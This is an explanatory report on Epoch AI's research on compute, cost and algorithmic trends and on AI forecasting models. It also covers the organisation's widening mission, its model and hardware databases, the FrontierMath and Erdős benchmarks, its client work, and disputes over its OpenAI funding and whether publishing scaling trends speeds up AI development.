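Peak speed per dollar of list price only approximates what a developer pays. Epoch AI now estimates the price per GPU by dividing the price of an eight-GPU server, including networking hardware, by eight and adjusting for inflation. Its 2024 figure for improvement in speed per dollar was about 30 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. This is far below "Huang's law", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) attributes part of the difference to Huang's law comparing chips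 that use different number formats, from 16 bits down to 4. Huang's law gives nearly double the rate of progress that the paper found.

### Spending on training runs

Ben Cottier combined the price trend with the compute spreadsheet in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). For each of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, he calculated

cost = training compute / (FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation rate × working life of the hardware)

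with a utilisation rate of 35 per cent and a working life of two years. For GPT-3 this gives about $700,000 at the average price of computation, or $1.1 million with the price and speed of the chip that OpenAI actually used. Those are well below the outside estimate of $4.6 million, because Cottier counted only the share of the hardware's purchase price that the final run used up. He left out electricity, which he put at about a fifth of the hardware cost, and any cloud provider's profit.

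Costs had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90 per cent interval 0.37 to 0.56), or about threefold. This is close to the growth in compute, 0.7, minus the improvement in prices, 0.12. The study therefore adds little independent evidence, and any error in the compute estimates carries over to its results. Cottier found much slower growth, 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, for 25 large-scale systems since late 2015.

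The choice between these rates made a large difference to the forecast. Cotra had capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output, which for the United States in 2021 was $233 billion. Cottier started from Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics that he estimated had cost $3.27 million in mid-2022. The most expensive training run would reach the cap in 2032 at the faster rate and in 2047 at the slower one. Cottier's own best guess was 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062, and he warned that it rested partly on intuition.

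Cottier knew the slower rate could not last and that the two AlphaGo outliers had pulled it down, but he still thought spending on the largest runs was growing more slowly than spending on the rest. Epoch AI later estimated that spending on large-scale models was growing 2.4-fold a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude, which is closer to the rate for all systems. At that rate, spending would grow from Minerva's cost to the cap by about 2035.

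### Progress in algorithms

Algorithmic progress has no natural unit, so researchers usually express it as the reduction in compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown had done this for a single target, AlexNet's accuracy, but the size of the reduction depends on the target. Old algorithms can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, which makes new ones look unimportant, but they might never reach a hard target, however much compute they use.

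Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided choosing a target. They fitted one equation to the published results of more than a hundred classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

accuracy = σ(compute term) × σ(data term)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Each term rises with the logarithm of the resource and with the year of publication. Because the equation multiplies the two parts, abundant compute cannot fully make up for a shortage of images.

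Dividing the effect of one more year by the effect of more compute shows how much extra compute a year of research is equivalent to. Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimates are 0.159 for the year and 0.154 for the natural logarithm of compute. The ratio is 1.03, so a year of research has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^1.03, or 2.8. After resampling the data many times, they reported a slightly slower average rate of progress, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every 8.95 months. This is a reduction of 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, compared with the 0.10 to 0.15 that Cotra had assumed.

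"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" also divides the credit for past improvements among algorithms, compute and data. The gain from each depends on the order in which the old model's year (a stand-in for its algorithms), compute and data are replaced with the new model's, so the paper averages over every possible order. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, algorithms account for 65 per cent of the gain in accuracy and compute for 35 per cent. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger model from 2022, algorithms account for 42 per cent, compute for 44 and data for 15.

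The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is wide, from 3.55 to 25.4 months, and includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The study suggested that Cotra had been too cautious, but it could not rule out the two-year halving time at the fast end of her range.

Erdil and Besiroglu found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. They attributed the difference to AlexNet being an easy target and to the re-running of old networks with modern software, which gives those networks the benefit of later improvements. The first reason looks weak, because their own equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60 per cent accuracy, close to AlexNet's, and Hernandez and Brown's figure was 16 months. The halving time is 5.4 months at 84 per cent and falls below a month only at 88 per cent, around the best results of the time.

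The method underestimates algorithmic progress if the teams with the best algorithms in a given year also have the biggest computers, because the equation attributes some of their algorithmic advantage to compute. The estimate is too high if the best algorithms come from teams with small budgets. The same problem affects Epoch AI's later work on language models, but the current estimate of threefold a year (0.48 orders of magnitude) is close to the result for images.

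| Growth in orders of magnitude per year | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's first study | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Spending on the largest runs | 0.15 after 2025 | 0.2 (0.49 for all systems) | 0.38 |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

### What the rates do to a date

Suppose transformative AI needs ten orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest training run. The table below shows how long it would take to close that gap at OpenAI's 2018 growth rate for compute and at the two rates Sevilla and colleagues found for regular and large-scale models. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the size of the gap is invented and the rates would not stay constant.

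| Growth in training compute | Years, compute alone | Years, with algorithms improving by 0.40 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 9 | 7 |
| 0.6 orders of magnitude a year | 17 | 10 |
| 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | 25 | 12 |

With compute alone, the choice of trend changes the date by sixteen years. The middle row also shows why a forecast needs a limit on spending. If prices improve by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, the other 0.48 has to come from larger budgets. Over 17 years, that multiplies the cost of a training run by about a hundred million. Starting from Minerva's cost, a run would reach over $300 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

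### The input that trends could not supply

The fourth input, the compute that a transformative model requires, is an amount rather than a rate of change. Forecasters can't look it up in a spreadsheet because nobody has trained such a model.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it badly wrong. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective it criticizes is more forgiving. It argues that the extreme estimates in Cotra's model roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible estimate, a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours or days, hardly changes the result.

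The measured rates also affect this dispute. For the family of estimates to which Cotra gave most weight, the central requirement ranged from about 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP. If effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes nine years to cover those five orders of magnitude. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes less than five. Faster growth makes the unknown requirement matter less, but it doesn't show which end of the range is right.

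Epoch AI supported some work on the requirement itself. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt re-examined the estimate based on evolution as part of an Epoch AI mentorship programme, working about ten hours a week for two months. They published their work as a draft that they did not expect to develop much further. Epoch AI's own researchers tried to estimate the requirement without relying on biology.

### The Direct Approach

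Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu published this attempt in 2023 as the Direct Approach, which derives the compute requirement from scaling laws for language models. The Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues had split a model's loss into a floor, which reflects how unpredictable human text is, and an excess, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. The excess measures how far the model's predictions are from the way people write.

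Now imagine a judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely each of them is to write each word, gains an average amount of evidence per token equal to the excess loss. The number of tokens such a judge needs is therefore

tokens needed = ln(odds required) / excess loss

Barnett and Besiroglu estimated how much text an ideal judge would need to tell a model's writing from a person's. The judge needs more text as the model's prediction error gets closer to the lowest achievable. Human readers need more text than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the estimate by a factor for human limitations. They argued that once a model can write something as long as a scientific paper without an expert noticing the difference, it can probably do the intellectual work that goes into such papers. They treated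 the compute needed to train that model as an upper limit, since developers might find a way to automate the same work with less compute.

With Chinchilla's compute, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a lowest possible excess of 0.24. An ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 then needs ln(100) / 0.24, or about 19 tokens, and a reader ten times slower needs about 190. To fool that reader for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a paper, the excess has to fall to 0.0046, about fifty times lower. Because it falls only as the 0.15th power of compute, this takes about 10¹¹ times as much compute, or roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. This estimate is in the middle of Cotra's range and doesn't rely on any assumption about brains.

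The main objection is that a model that can write like a scientist may not be able to do science. A paper leaves out most of the months of work behind it. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are ordinary phrasing, while a paper's value may depend on a few numbers that a reader can't check without repeating the experiment. One reply is that an expert with enough time would eventually catch a model that invents its results, but the crucial quantity is then how slow the reader is, which nobody has measured for this kind of work. The length of text that counts as transformative is also a matter of judgement. Together, the reader's slowness and the length of text play much the same role as the effective horizon in Cotra's model, which is her largest source of uncertainty.

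The extrapolation is also very sensitive to how the formula is fitted. In 2024 Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the Chinchilla data from a graph and concluded that Hoffmann's team had fitted the formula badly. With their corrected version, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP, several hundred times less than with the original.

### Running out of text

A model of the kind in this calculation would also need a lot of training data. By Hoffmann's formula, the best use of 10³⁵ FLOP involves about 4 × 10¹⁸ tokens, which is far more text than people have put on the public internet.

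Villalobos and five colleagues had raised the general problem in October 2022, in the paper *Will we run out of data?* They used the number of internet users and how much each one writes to estimate how much text people produce. They estimated the growth of training datasets both from the historical trend and from how much data developers could use with future compute budgets. They projected that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and Wikipedia, before 2026. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

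In 2024 the team moved the date back. It estimated the usable stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages trained models about as well as edited sources did, which removed the reason for treating high-quality text as a separate and much smaller supply. They had also found that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss of quality. The first projection had erred more in its assumption about which text was good enough to use than in its treatment of dataset growth. Under both projections, progress could continue after the text ran out, since developers can also generate data or use pictures and video.

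### Models of timing and takeoff

Epoch AI's modelling work began with explaining other people's forecasts. Before the launch, Anson Ho wrote guides to biological anchors and to a 2021 report by Tom Davidson on "semi-informative priors". In the report, Davidson considers what someone should expect if they know almost nothing about how AI works, only that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not yet succeeded.

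Davidson's report extends a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose the chance of success in the first year, 1956, was 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 364, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 4 per cent. Davidson's central estimate was 8 per cent, because he also considered versions in which an "attempt" is a certain amount of research or a certain percentage increase in compute. Research and compute had both been growing quickly, so a single year could contain many attempts. For these versions, a record of training compute could help even a forecaster who distrusted comparisons with the brain.

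Davidson's next model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), dealt with the "how" in Epoch AI's mission. In this framework, inspired by biological anchors, AI becomes more capable as training compute grows and algorithms improve. It adds a feedback loop in which AI does a larger share of research tasks and speeds up the design of chips and algorithms, so the next systems arrive sooner. The model also lets investment rise as people notice what AI can do. "Takeoff" is the period between AI that could perform 20 per cent of the tasks people do with their minds and AI that could perform all of them.

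Davidson had a version of this in a spreadsheet by December 2021. In his *Takeoff speeds report* he thanks Sevilla, Roldán and others at Epoch AI for programming the full model and building an interactive version. Visitors to its website can change inputs, such as the compute requirement or the rate of algorithmic progress, and see how the forecast dates change. With Davidson's own settings, the median date for human-level AI was 2043, about ten years earlier than in Cotra's model.

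### Whether forecasters changed their inputs

There are few documented cases of a forecaster changing an input because of Epoch AI's data. The true influence may be larger, since forecasters often don't record why they changed a number, but several of the most likely examples show something else.

Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 in August 2022, after the compute paper and the GPU study had come out. She did so mainly because she now had in mind a less demanding kind of transformative system, and thought that training it might not require such long tasks. The price data matched her existing assumption, so she had no reason from them to change it. Cottier, in turn, took the spending cap in his study from her.

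Later in 2022, Hobbhahn published a critique of biological anchors, arguing that algorithmic progress was faster than it assumed. As Astral Codex Ten points out, he was right and had two more years of data than Cotra. He was also one of Epoch AI's founders, so his critique is little evidence of how widely the data was used outside Epoch.

Davidson's model fits less well with the idea that better data lead to better inputs. According to the blog, he, like Cotra, expected algorithms to improve by only about 30 per cent a year. In December 2022, while their colleagues were helping Davidson with his code, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the rate for image classifiers at about 150 per cent. Davidson may have settled his inputs earlier, or doubted that a result about image classifiers applied to AI in general.

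The clearest case came in 2025, when John Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with figures from Epoch AI. These included measurements from 2020 to 2025 and projections based on companies' plans. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In Crox's figures it grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. The median date in Davidson's model moved from 2043 to 2030. The founders had hoped the two strands would work together in this way, but it happened three years after the launch, and Crox was evaluating an old forecast rather than revising his own.

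*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, cites Epoch AI's figures on compute. Kokotajlo has praised Cotra's framework, but according to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, his main change to it was to replace the biological comparisons with his own estimate of the compute required, the one input he could not get from Epoch AI's trend data.

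## How the mission widened after 2022

By 2025, when John Crox put new figures into Davidson's model, Epoch AI had gone from describing itself mainly as a forecaster of transformative AI to presenting itself as a source of public information about AI in general. In September 2026 it listed about fifteen public datasets, including one descended from the original spreadsheet.

### How the stated aim changed

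The fullest account of the wider mission is Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), an essay that Sevilla wrote because people kept asking him what the organisation was. Its wording falls between the early statements and the current one:

| Statement | Aim |
|---|---|
| Founding announcement, June 2022 | Clarify "when and how" transformative AI will arrive |
| 2022 impact report | Forecast transformative AI and enable better governance during the economic transition |
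| *What is Epoch?*, June 2025 | Improve society's understanding of "the trajectory of AI" |
| About page, September 2026 | Improve society's understanding of AI's "drivers, progress, and impact" |

In the impact report, Epoch AI had already gone beyond dates, proposing to study the economic effects of advanced AI and "which levers can be used to influence AI progress". The two later aims omit transformative AI, governance and the levers. In 2025 Sevilla wrote that the organisation made no policy recommendations and was neutral on whether advancing AI would benefit society. On the donation site every.org, Epoch AI uses an intermediate wording, "trajectory and governance".

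Sevilla gave three reasons for the work as he now described it. People make better decisions on average when they know more about AI. Unless someone makes an effort to publish information about AI, most of it stays with a few people close to the technology, and policymakers, journalists and other industries get a partial and delayed view. And because AI changes quickly, an organisation trying to explain it has to change its focus fairly often.

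These are reasons for informing the public, but Sevilla did not explain why Epoch AI had dropped transformative AI from its mission. Several explanations are plausible. The phrase assumes that AI will have enormous effects, which many of the people Epoch AI now wanted to reach would have disputed. Its staff disagreed about whether advancing AI was good, and a neutral aim gave them something they could all work on. It had also begun to sell research to technology companies, investors and the electricity industry, customers who usually ask about chips, costs and power demand. None of this shows that the founders had lost interest in their original question.

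Epoch AI has also changed how it describes its own history. On its About page, it now writes that the volunteers thought the industry needed more rigour in place of "hype and vibes", and that they founded the organisation to do more research on trends. Research on trends was half of the 2022 agenda. The account leaves out the other half, models to forecast when and how advanced AI would arrive, which makes the change of direction look smaller than it was.

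### From a shared sheet to a staffed database

The volunteers' dataset stayed in a Google spreadsheet until 22 January 2024, when staff replaced it with a table on the website that runs on Airtable, an online database service. The old spreadsheet, Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), is still online with "DEPRECATED" at the top.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* shows that the work had become more formal by then. Staff, contractors and volunteers could all propose models, but a database manager, Robi Rahman, reviewed outside submissions. He filled in missing fields and checked whether a model's size and compute looked reasonable beside others from the same year. New entries were labelled "Unverified" until he had seen them, and entries with known but uncorrected mistakes were labelled "Wrong". A script updated the citation counts every month. Epoch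 AI still paid outsiders for finding missing models, as the volunteers had done in 2021. The guide credits 21 people with collecting the data, compared with nine in early 2022.

| Date | Models | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 139 | First release of parameter counts |
| July 2022 | 238 | Systems in the study of the parameter gap |
| June 2024 | over 800 | Notable models |
| June 2026 | 3,545 | All recorded models |
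| November 2026 | 3,731 | All recorded models, of which 1,128 are notable |

Much of the apparent growth comes from a change in what the database covers. The 2024 figure is from the launch of Epoch AI's data hub, which published notable models alongside a separate list of over 180 large ones, each trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. In July 2025 Epoch AI extended its documentation to every model it had recorded, including those it found while studying algorithms or biology. The number of notable models has grown by about 40 per cent since 2024, while the published total has more than quadrupled.

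A model now needs only reliable evidence that it exists, a component that learns, and an actual training run. Staff then decide separately whether it is notable. Under the current rules, Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it meets any of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations, up from 1,000 in the earlier rules
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
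- more than a million users a month
- the best result at the time on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models)
- historical importance, or similar significance in the judgement of staff.

The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. Once that model has cost $500 million, for example, another must have cost $5 million to qualify on this ground. Historical importance still requires judgement. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed and mattered. A theoretical work on similar machines does not qualify, because nobody trained a model for it.

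Epoch AI's stated rules differ across its site. Its public database page still gives the old threshold of 1,000 citations and defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute, while its guide to the database's fields defines them as the top five. The growth rate at the frontier hardly depends on whether five or ten models are counted, but anyone reproducing a published trend needs to know which definition it is based on.

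An automated search finds new models every week, and staff add others by hand. The best-known releases usually appear in the database within days, while obscure ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018 and weaker for fields such as audio. The database has only 215 models from before 2010.

Many rows are also incomplete. By November 2026, 64 per cent of models had a parameter count and 38 per cent, or 1,429, had an estimate of training compute. Only 63 models had a recorded utilisation rate, so estimates based on hardware still depend heavily on an assumed rate.

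### Chips, clusters and data centres

The newer tables describe the hardware used for the models. One lists more than 170 machine learning chips, with their specifications and prices. Researchers can use it to separate the sources of improvement in chips. When Epoch AI launched the table, it estimated that GPUs' raw operations per second were growing by about 20 per cent a year, and treated the gains from specialised circuits and less precise number formats separately. Another table covers more than 500 clusters of chips that work together. For each cluster, Epoch AI records the chip type, location and performance, and estimates the cost and power draw.

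The data centre tracker estimates each site's power capacity and construction timeline, mainly from satellite images and permits. Permits can show what a company plans to build, and successive images show how far construction has got. In September 2026 the largest site in the data was the one Amazon had built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI put its capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts, its cost at $35 billion and its computing power at the equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

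An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole site could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and would take around three weeks to reach the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Tracking buildings is useful when developers no longer publish their training compute, because a construction site is harder to hide than the details of a training run. The calculation gives only an upper limit on what a company could train there, since the site may also run experiments and serve customers.

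Other tables cover AI's effects and the industry around it, which the 2022 research agenda hardly mentioned. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips and how much memory and other components chipmakers use. It also tracks the revenue and staffing of AI companies, polls employed Americans on how they use AI at work, and publishes summary data from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 Americans between 2022 and 2025.

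### The FrontierMath benchmark

Sevilla judged FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems for testing AI, to be the organisation's best-known project by 2025. Epoch AI built it on commission from OpenAI, and he wrote that they chose mathematics to test how well AI could solve new and difficult reasoning problems. Mathematicians wrote and checked the problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

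Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model can reason at length and run Python programs before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. Another program compares this with the correct answer and awards one point or none. A model that uses more than a million tokens on a problem gets no point unless it has already submitted an answer. This makes marking easy and objective, but because no proof is required, a model can earn the point without being able to prove that its answer is right.

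The main set has three levels of difficulty, Tiers 1 to 3. Tier 4 is a smaller set of exceptionally hard problems, and scores on it have risen quickly. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of the 48 private problems, or 13 per cent, in each of two runs, and 8 different problems across both. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 31 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro, which also solved half of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

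By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. It then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site QbitAI (量子位). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was now too easy for its scores to distinguish the best models.

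Corrections to FrontierMath complicate the comparison. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch AI staff found that a grading program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, and that another problem was misstated. In a larger review in June, staff corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so errors affected 42 per cent of the benchmark. The present version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, including twelve public examples.

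The review found faults in 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. If every fault had made its problem impossible to answer correctly, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 per cent could have been about three-fifths of the highest possible score. That is the extreme case, since some faults probably did not affect the marking. The improvement in 2026 was large either way, but the published scores may exaggerate it.

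### Problems that nobody has solved

A test made of solved problems stops being useful once models can solve them all, so Epoch AI has turned to unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 unsolved problems for their importance and difficulty. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

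Open problems have no answer key, so a model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem and may spend up to $300 and three days. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent, and the other four solved none.

Staff also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, outside the official test. It solved three more problems, each at a cost of more than $300, so the smaller official budget explains at least part of its low official score. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, but 63 problems were still unsolved.

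The test measures the ability to write proofs in Lean as well as to discover them. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing, but the later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because an advanced result it relied on was not yet in Lean's library. A model might find a solution but run out of money while writing it in Lean. Mistakes in the Lean statements could also let a model pass without solving the intended problem. Google had already translated 50 of the statements, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. Epoch AI was still looking for experts to review them when it announced the test.

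In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom argue that earlier successes with open problems were not a systematic study. AI companies had announced striking solutions without disclosing how many problems they had tried or how much they had spent. A fixed list of problems and a fixed budget at least make the failures visible. As solutions become public, later models may learn them during training, so Epoch AI expects to have to remove some problems from comparisons.

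### Independent tests and a single score

Epoch AI also runs other people's benchmarks and publishes the results on a dashboard that covers more than 40 evaluations, including tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. In each run, a model uses software to answer a set of questions, and Epoch AI gets a score that doesn't depend on the developer's own report.

The software used for testing can affect the result. GPT-5.2 Pro's connection kept timing out, so staff entered the FrontierMath problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, where the model scored a record 31 per cent.

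In 2025 Sevilla was undecided about testing models before release. Such testing would improve the staff's expertise, but confidentiality agreements might stop them from publishing what they learned. Epoch AI has since tested at least GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra before release, and published scores for both.

Different models have often taken different tests, and old tests become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one score. It uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. Here the models take the place of people and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

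expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The symbol σ stands for the same S-shaped curve as in the study of image classifiers. Each model has one capability value. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

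On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27 per cent, and one with a capability of 150 should score 73 per cent. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the stronger model should score only 27 per cent. The two benchmarks can share a scale if the stronger model has taken both, even if the weaker model has taken only the easier one. Chains of such overlaps connect models from different years. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

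The index is most useful for following progress over several years, because a single benchmark rarely lasts that long. But it reduces each model to one number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at office work can get the same score as one that is fairly good at both. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index, but three points behind it on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis.

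### Research for paying clients

Companies and governments pay Epoch AI for data, tests, reports and advice. A typical commission produces a short private report for the client and a public dataset. For example, Sentinel Bio, a funder concerned with biological risks, wanted to know about AI models trained on biological sequences. It received an analysis of its questions, and Epoch AI released the data it had collected. Sevilla wrote that such work subsidises the free datasets and helps the staff see which questions are urgent. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants do so that it does not subsidise its clients.

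On its funding page, Epoch AI names its larger clients, though it may leave out work worth less than $30,000. The following list is a selection:

| Client | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2024/25 | Consultations |
| Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) | 2024/25 | Joint report on the energy demand of AI training |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | 2025 | Research on scaling up reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward |
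| xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| EU AI Office | 2026 | Technical consultations |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | Test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Audit of FrontierMath data; software to check solutions to open problems |

Epoch AI prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, and projects that it can publish and learn from. In 2025 Sevilla listed five questions the organisation asks before accepting a commission. The current list has a sixth, whether Epoch AI will have full editorial independence. Some work for governments stays private because the subject is sensitive.

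### How much forecasting remains

Epoch AI still makes forecasts, mostly of specific quantities. Its researchers have examined whether companies can keep scaling up AI until 2030 and whether they could spread one training run over several sites. They have also projected how many notable models will pass each of four compute thresholds, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, by 2030 (reproduced on Longterm Wiki). A regulator deciding which models a law should cover can use that projection without having any view about transformative AI.

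The nearest successor to the modelling work of 2022 is GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in March 2025. Like Davidson's model, it connects investment, computation and automation in a loop. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more of the economy's tasks, and the extra output can pay for more investment. Users can change the assumptions and see the effect on wages and growth. GATE mainly projects a path for the whole economy, though that path still depends heavily on when AI can do most work.

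Besiroglu and three colleagues, including Matthew Barnett, left Epoch AI in 2025 to found a start-up, Mechanize. Besiroglu and Barnett were the two researchers who had developed the Direct Approach. Sevilla's essay of June that year describes data, benchmarks, evaluations and consulting in turn, but has no separate section on forecasting models.

The website gives a similar impression in 2026. None of the datasets that Epoch AI listed in September is a forecast. In the menu on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, "Future of AI" is one of fourteen topics, alongside others such as chips, energy, company finances and open models. A menu is a crude guide to how people spend their time, and others can use many of the measurements in their own forecasts, as Crox showed. But the research openings on Epoch AI's recruitment page, *Join us in understanding the path of AI*, also point towards measurement.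 One is for researchers to study AI capabilities and where those capabilities are heading, and another is for an engineer to build cybersecurity tests.

People are still interested in the founders' original question. In the newsletter where he cited the Capabilities Index, Zvi wrote that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but that it also might not.

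## Disputes over funding, neutrality and effects on AI progress

When Epoch AI announced its launch in June 2022, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how Epoch decided what to study and how to present the results. The reader thought forecasts of transformative AI could be extremely valuable, but worried about getting more people excited about building larger models. The announcement linked to an article in The Economist that showed the team's data under the heading "The blessings of scale".

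### Whether publishing trends encourages scaling

A chart of training compute can help companies plan as well as forecast. If larger training runs keep producing better models, a company can use the trend to estimate what its rivals will spend next. People who consider advanced AI dangerous think that anything that brings forward the next large run leaves less time to make AI safe.

Sevilla replied that talking about scaling was unlikely to make major companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to do so. He wished more researchers would think about how publications can do harm. But he believed people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss these matters openly and would benefit from seeing the best available estimates.

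Staff told colleagues when they intended to publish something, so that anyone could object. Sevilla recalled three long discussions of this kind, none of which led to a substantial change. He also recalled at least three occasions when the team dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Outsiders cannot judge those decisions, because listing the topics would draw attention to them.

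The history of the field supports Sevilla's point about incentives. OpenAI had published a steeper compute trend in 2018, and it released GPT-3 two years before Epoch AI launched. By Epoch AI's estimates, compute for notable models was growing no faster in 2025 than before the launch. If Epoch AI had greatly increased spending, that growth would probably have sped up, though it might otherwise have slowed.

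His argument became harder to defend as the audience widened. In 2025 he wrote that up-to-date data on AI is crucial for investment decisions, and Epoch AI's clients have included the investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater. If the data improve such decisions, some presumably lead to more spending on AI. Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may help to advance the technology, but defends them by saying that their main purpose is public understanding. The clearest evidence of harm would be a company's or investor's own record that an Epoch AI report had persuaded it to pay for a larger training run, and the critics of 2022 had no such evidence.

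### Who paid for FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, concerned Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI. In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians writing the problems who was funding the work. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and promised not to email the problems or use online editing tools. The contractor believed that most of them assumed only Epoch AI would hold the questions and run the test.

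| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the main project | Nat Friedman, a technology investor, pays for a pilot |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, which has asked OpenAI for permission to reveal its role, announces FrontierMath without naming it |
| 20 December 2024 | With permission, Epoch AI thanks OpenAI in a new version of the paper; about seven hours later, OpenAI presents its o3 model |
| January 2025 | The contractor complains; Epoch AI apologises and publishes the main terms of the contract |
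| June 2025 | Sevilla sets rules for future benchmarks |

The o3 presentation drew attention to the benchmark because, as Fortune (2025) reported, the model scored just over 25 per cent, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2 per cent.

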